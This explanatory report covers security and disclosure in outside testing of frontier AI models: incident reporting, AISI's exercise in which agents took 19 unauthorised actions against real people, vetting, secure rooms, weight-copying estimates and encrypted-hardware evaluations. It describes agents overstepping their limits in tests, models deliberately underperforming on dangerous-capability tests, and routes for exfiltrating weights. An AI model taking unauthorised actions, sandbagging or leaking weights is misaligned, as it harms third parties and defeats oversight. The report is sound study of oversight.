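Even a broader definition would leave two gaps. The duty to report falls on the developer, not on a testing firm like Irregular. The report also goes to the government, and a state agency that receives a date and a short summary may not be able to warn the company whose systems the model entered.

Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report unexpected or alarming incidents before anyone suffers serious harm. To make this easier, they suggested letting companies send a brief notice first and a full report later, and submit anonymous, combined reports. They also wanted governments to be able to pass warnings on to vulnerable companies. Anonymous reports would suit testing firms particularly well, because a firm could report a fault in its own systems without exposing a client, but a legislature would first have to extend the reporting duty to these firms.

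They expected the EU's AI Act to give the European AI Office more information, which the Office can share with governments outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. An American company might then learn something useful from a report made in Brussels, but only if officials on both sides passed it along.

Computer crime laws may also apply. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, but prosecutors would have trouble showing intent because the intruder was a model and its operators thought it was in a simulation. The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victims were considering legal action, and none answered. A victim can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, so those who decide whether to notify it are also deciding whether anyone can hold them responsible.

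Hugging Face was in a stronger position because it detected the attack itself. It had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI notified it on 20 July, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It also told the public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. Smaller companies with weaker security are less likely to notice an intruder, so they depend more on the tester's honesty.

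### The UK institute's incident in the same week

AISI, the UK institute, had a separate failure at almost the same time and handled the information differently. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what they must not do with it.

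AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Irregular's connection had been open for months before Anthropic found it.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection, whereas Irregular had told OpenAI within two days of Anthropic's warning. AISI published its report the next day. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and said it had found no resulting harm.

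The report named both developers and counted each one's incidents. In its own post the same day, OpenAI referred to Anthropic only as "another lab". AISI apparently did not need to wait for either company to speak first, and readers learned about both companies' incidents at once.

AISI had an easier task in some respects. It is a government body and doesn't sell its services to the developers it tests. It had chosen to allow internet access itself, so it had no dispute with a client about who had made the mistake. It also had no stolen databases to report. Its report was still embarrassing, because AISI admitted that it had failed to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe the task was impossible without going out of bounds. A commercial vendor could publish most of the same facts about itself without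 naming its clients.

### Changes to outside testing

Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, reviewed its logs and promised much more human checking. It also plans to check fictional names again before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the test is designed. Justin Elze, technology chief at the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this seemed like a problem "you would have solved before offering your testing services". Irregular is preparing a white paper on how to run such tests safely. OpenAI said it would contribute, but Irregular's post gave no publication date.

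Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules, which it published on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Run tests without internet access by default, keep API keys outside the test environment, and check the set-up before every evaluation.
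- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" is better than a claim that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

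These rules address the causes of the failures well. Keeping API keys outside the environment also helps protect confidentiality, because a model that can't read its own key can't leave it somewhere public. But the published rules don't cover what happens after a failure, including how soon a tester must tell victims and whether it may warn its other clients.

On 4 August, OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to outside testing over the following weeks. The review was to cover how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, when a test should stop, and how to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". OpenAI also said it would bring together other developers, independent evaluators and national AI institutes to work on shared practices.

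The developers and testers still disagree somewhat about internet access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued in the Bloomberg story that tests must match the real threat as closely as possible, and real attackers use the internet. Anthropic will allow exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. This compromise seems sensible, but it gives the developer more say over how outsiders test its models. A developer could use the same power to refuse a test that it expected to go badly.

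Testers may also find it harder to get access to models. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before release. There is no public evidence that this was a response to AISI's report, and Anthropic had publicly accepted that its models behaved badly in AISI's tests. But an evaluator deciding how much to publish about its next failure will probably remember that AISI published a great deal and was then left out of testing a later model.

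## Vetted staff, secure rooms and encrypted hardware

A developer worried about leaks can vet testers more carefully before letting them in, which makes them less likely to want to leak. It can make them work in a guarded room, which limits what they can take out of it. It can also run the test on encrypted hardware, which hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer.

### Checking people and firms

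Developers publish little about how they vet testers, and much of the vetting probably depends on existing relationships. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), only evaluators with deep relationships with a developer, such as its own employees, tend to get its model weights.

Formal checks on individuals catch fairly specific problems. An identity check confirms that the person behind an account is who they claim to be. This would have helped Scale AI, where workers caught submitting gibberish disguised their identities and came back. Identity checks also make an NDA more credible, because the developer knows whom to sue. A background check looks for convictions, invented qualifications and bad references, but it would probably miss a contractor whose only warning sign was that they collected unreleased models as a hobby.

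Before granting a security clearance, a government also investigates a person's finances and foreign contacts. This can take months, and clearances are generally open only to citizens, so a developer that required them would exclude many of the best AI researchers.

A common check on firms is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the firm's security controls. The firm describes its own system and decides which parts the audit will cover. Every SOC 2 audit must include the security criteria, but the confidentiality criteria are optional. A firm can therefore get a clean report that leaves out a machine where a researcher keeps an API key, as METR's experience in March 2026 suggests.

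The audit also doesn't certify that nobody can break in, that the staff are honest, or that the firm is good at testing models. A developer would learn more by asking which systems will hold its model and checking that they are in the report. A Type 2 report, which covers a period of months, also has a list of the controls that failed when the auditor tested them, which is more useful than a badge on the firm's website.

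### Testing by the American government

Governments vet their testers to a standard that a private firm would struggle to match. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets also commits a crime, while a private tester who breaks an NDA usually risks only a lawsuit and the loss of future work.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. These gave it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has since changed its name again. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government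 test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. There, an evaluator can ask about a real weapon and check the answer against what the government knows.

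The developer gives up some control in return. Evaluators "from across government" may take part, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. A developer may trust CAISI's staff but be uneasy about the other agencies. Anthropic had a particular reason to be uneasy, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still pending when the new agreements appeared.

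Government institutes may also share findings with each other. Before the first American agreements, the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart. Sharing saves developers from repeating the same test for each government, but a developer that signs an agreement with one institute may in practice have its findings seen by two.

The agreements are voluntary, and in May the institute still had no permanent basis in law. This affects confidentiality as well as access, because a developer handing over a model without safeguards would want to know that the same office, under the same rules, will still be responsible for it in two years.

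### Anthropic's nuclear tests

The best-documented test in a classified setting is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US energy department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. It began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

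Anthropic could hardly have done this testing alone. A tester has to know how bombs work to judge whether an answer about bomb design is dangerous, and most people who know are not allowed to explain it to an AI company. So NNSA staff themselves spent a year attacking the models in a secure environment.

The two sides then built a classifier, a filter that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got round this as follows:

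1. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations from NNSA's example prompts and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked the results against the right answers, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. With no false alarms, every error was a missed dangerous prompt, so the misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, and dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives the dangerous share.

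Artificial data let each side keep its secrets, but it made the test somewhat easier. Real traffic is very different from the test data, because almost nobody asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Anthropic did find false alarms after it deployed the classifier. Events in the Middle East had led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

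The public also learned less than it would from an ordinary evaluation. In 2024 Firstpost noted that Anthropic had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work. Anthropic's later account gives the classifier's scores but leaves out how much nuclear help the models could give without it. Some of that information has to stay secret, but a one-line conclusion, such as whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one, would be much easier to publish safely.

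Guarded government sites can also hold a developer's weights. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory wanted the model for research rather than testing, but OpenAI evidently accepted that a copy could run on someone else's machine if the site was secure enough.

### A reading room for weights

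Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed something similar for private auditors. They were responding to the Mistral and LLaMA leaks, which they expected would lead developers to offer outsiders only an API. They thought this would go too far. A tester with only an API can try prompts and read answers, but can't look inside the model for what caused those answers. Many methods for studying a model's inner workings require gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if each weight changed slightly, and an ordinary API doesn't provide them.

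One solution is to have the auditor work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a kind of room that intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand in their phones and belongings at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, staff regularly search for devices left behind, and armed guards protect the facility. Inside, the auditor can work freely with the complete model.

A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer or external display. It would do little except log the auditor in and connect to the developer's research system. The developer could watch for unusual behaviour and lock the laptop remotely. This limits copying to what appears on the screen, which the auditor could still photograph at home.

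Volkov and colleagues believed that SCIFs could easily be worth the money if they were in universities and cities with many AI researchers, perhaps using rooms that universities already have. They offered no figures, and wondered whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. A 20% cut would stretch a two-week test to two and a half weeks, which a developer could accommodate, but a tenfold cut would stretch it to 20 weeks, and the model would be out before the auditor finished.

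A secure room also restricts only what leaves it. The developer still decides what to put inside, just as OpenAI decided what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could use at its offices. The developer can read the auditor's test questions if it owns the computer in the room.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The case for secure rooms and locked-down laptops rests on the size of the model's weights. One terabyte (10¹² bytes) is a reasonable estimate for a large model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte.

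| Route | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection at 1 gigabit per second | 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds | About 2.2 hours |
| Text at 200 bytes per second | 10¹² bytes ÷ 200 bytes per second = 5 × 10⁹ seconds | About 158 years |

Both figures assume an uninterrupted connection at full speed and an uncompressed file. The rate for text is generous, since 200 bytes per second is about 2,000 English words a minute, several times faster than most people read. An insider could copy the model over a network cable in an hour or two, but copying it from a screen would take longer than a lifetime.

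The limit has to apply to all of a tester's sessions combined. A thousand simultaneous sessions at 200 bytes per second each would cut the time needed to copy the weights from 158 years to 58 days. The thief would also need a way to encode the weights in the text, because a model's ordinary answers don't contain them.

The calculation leaves out the ways to profit from a model without copying it. One week of text at the same rate comes to 121 megabytes, or about 20 million words. That is probably enough to train a smaller model to imitate the original on a particular subject. If the text includes the chain of thought, the imitation will be better.

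People can also memorize a release date or the idea behind a new training method, and no guard can find a memory in a search. Either secret fits into one sentence, which takes about a second to transmit. An encryption key is even shorter, at 32 bytes, and if a thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, the key could be worth as much as the terabyte. So the 158-year figure is a good reason to think that a secure room protects weights, but it is almost no evidence that the room protects its other secrets.

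### How encrypted hardware hides both sides' secrets

Testers have a good reason to hide their questions from the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous abilities, or to behave safely only on the test. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models.

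Normally one side has to trust the other. If the tester sends questions through an API, the developer can read them, unless it keeps a promise of zero data retention. If the developer sends its weights to the tester, the tester can copy them. A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, lets the two meet on a machine that neither can look into. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which in slightly simplified form goes like this:

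1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with suitable chips. Whoever rents it can turn it off, but gets no other special power over it.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who inspects the memory from outside finds only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the hashes with a private key that it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it.
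4. Each side asks for this signed report, known as an attestation. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the same software from public source code. Each request includes a random number, so nobody can answer it with an old report.
5. Each side opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights, the tester sends the questions, and both send the code they want to run.
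6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, delivers the results to whichever side the two agreed on, and shuts down.

Step 4, the "remote proof", assures the tester, who may be far from the machine, that it is running the agreed program and not a copy that also sends the questions to the developer.

Step 6 is difficult because the code can be secret too. The developer's code shows how the model is built, and the tester's may show how the tester scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side doesn't need to know what the hidden parts do.

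If the two sides want to write code that works together, they can first exchange a mock model with the same inputs and outputs as the real one, and made-up questions in the same format as the real ones.

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers a related use, in which a developer runs its model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights to the servers' owner. It presents a design and lists risks, but reports no experiment. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key service releases the key only to an enclave with a valid attestation. The weak point is whoever sets the key service's rules. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could change one rule and get the key.

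For the most dangerous models, the white paper follows an earlier RAND report in recommending that the key be created inside the enclave and never leave it. The chief executive of Pattern Labs, now Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two recommendations are not fully independent. OpenAI (2024) also listed confidential computing for AI chips among the protections it was exploring.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

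OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this kind of work, ran a first trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, using an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The trial used no secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

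The trial measured how long two organisations would need to agree on a computation and run it. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest proposing, reading and approving code. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the other side, which a developer would not accept for a real model.

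The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

- AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.
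- Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the answers itself, and its staff judged them.

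*Double Blind Evals* gives no safety scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can work, but not whether Gemini is safe. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was one of Google's smaller models and already public. A leak of its weights would have hurt Google, but much less than a leak of the weights of the company's next flagship model.

The paper reports three gaps. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

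Together, these gaps meant that AVERI still had to trust Google quite a lot. Google was the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its questions, and it owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The enclave was an improvement on an API, because Google would have had to cheat deliberately to read the prompts, whereas with an API it could read them by keeping a log. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, would help, though Google might not like sending its weights to Microsoft, even encrypted.

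### Known weaknesses and costs

The guarantees depend on secrets stored in the chip, and researchers have extracted them from several chips. In 2025 a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker who fits a device between a computer's processor and its memory can extract keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD chips. The attacker can then defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run a model without an enclave while the attestation still looks valid.

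Such attacks require someone to open the machine, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that computers in guarded data centres are safer. Guards do protect against outside intruders, but they offer less protection when the tester is trying to keep information from the company that guards the data centre.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, in which researchers used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's older Milan server chips. Anyone who has that secret can sign false attestations. The two parties planning a test can refuse chips with known flaws, but they can't rule out unpublished ones.

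Mistakes in the surrounding software are probably more common than broken chips. Before WhatsApp launched AI features that run in enclaves, its owner, Meta, had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the system. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them severe. For instance, the system loaded some settings after the chip had computed its hashes. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to add malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. An attacker could also have reused old attestations, because they contained no random number from the user.

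Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits found no fundamental flaw in the idea of enclaves, but expected other projects to repeat these mistakes. Meta made them despite its wealth and large security team, so a five-person evaluator should not try to build its own enclave.

Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing power that encrypted hardware needs at below 5%. Model size is a bigger problem. The 2026 pilot ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of those for its weights alone. The chips would constantly exchange data over links that also need protection. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But Trask and colleagues warned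 after the 2024 trial that even the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a model.

### Do tight controls make testing worse?

Many testers would object that these security measures make their work slower and shallower, and restrict it to a few approved organisations. Each objection has some merit, though less for some controls than for others.

**Speed.** Testers often get a model only days before release, so a month of legal negotiation could last several times as long as the testing period. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck for enclaves. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, a developer and a tester could sign the contract and approve the code once, on an old model, and reuse both for the next release. This would remove most of those 28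 minutes, as long as the test stayed the same.

**Depth** depends on the kind of test. The table gives a judgement based on how the designs work, since nobody has compared them on the same model.

| Test | Secure room | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of secret questions | Works, but the developer may see the questions | Works well |
| Improvised attack, where each prompt depends on the last answer | Works well | Works if both sides approve a program for live conversation |
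| Study of the model's inner workings | Works well | Works for measurements that both sides approve in advance |
| Long hacking exercise with many tools | Works if the simulated network is in the room | Difficult, because the tools also have to run inside |

Enclaves are poorly suited to exploratory testing. Good testers follow up odd results with experiments that nobody planned. If each new experiment needs another round of approval, testers will run fewer of them, and the developer will learn what the testers suspect.

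Enclaves can let testers do more than question a model. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has designed one that would let auditors record a model's internal activity, steer the model and measure gradients, while limiting what data they can take away. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services and so has an interest in the idea, describes a demonstration using an interpretability tool from the UK institute. If developers accepted this, the extra security would give testers deeper access than they have through an ordinary API, because developers would have less to fear from testing.

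A secure room has the same advantage. It should be compared with the access testers would otherwise get, which for weights is usually none. But developers would do more harm than good by requiring a guarded room for work that testers now do comfortably through an API.

Vetting favours people with the right nationality, employer or personal connections. Clearances and audits take time and money, so firms that already have them have an advantage over newcomers. The same few firms then test every developer's models, so a mistake at one firm affects everyone, as happened at Irregular.

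Volkov and colleagues argued that secure rooms could instead open up research that is now possible only inside the companies, because a room at a university would need computers powerful enough to run the largest models, which academics rarely have. This is plausible if the university decides who may book the room, but a developer given that choice will probably invite the people it already knows.

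In principle, enclaves improve on ordinary tests because the developer mainly has to trust the code rather than the tester. An unknown graduate student with a good set of questions is then not much riskier than METR, as long as the approved program returns only scores. If it returned full answers, the student could use them to train an imitation of the model or, if the model lacked safeguards, to learn something dangerous.

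People who can't afford to run enclaves would need someone else to run them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs simpler bureaucracy and infrastructure that can grow. The American government took a small step in this direction in March 2026, when CAISI agreed to do joint research with OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, the data or the questions stay confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The results are meant to inform voluntary standards.

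With a standard set-up, developers could no longer use the risk of model theft as an excuse to refuse outside testers. They could still refuse because they had no time or expected an embarrassing result. Neither the American agreements nor the Google pilot requires a developer to submit its next model.
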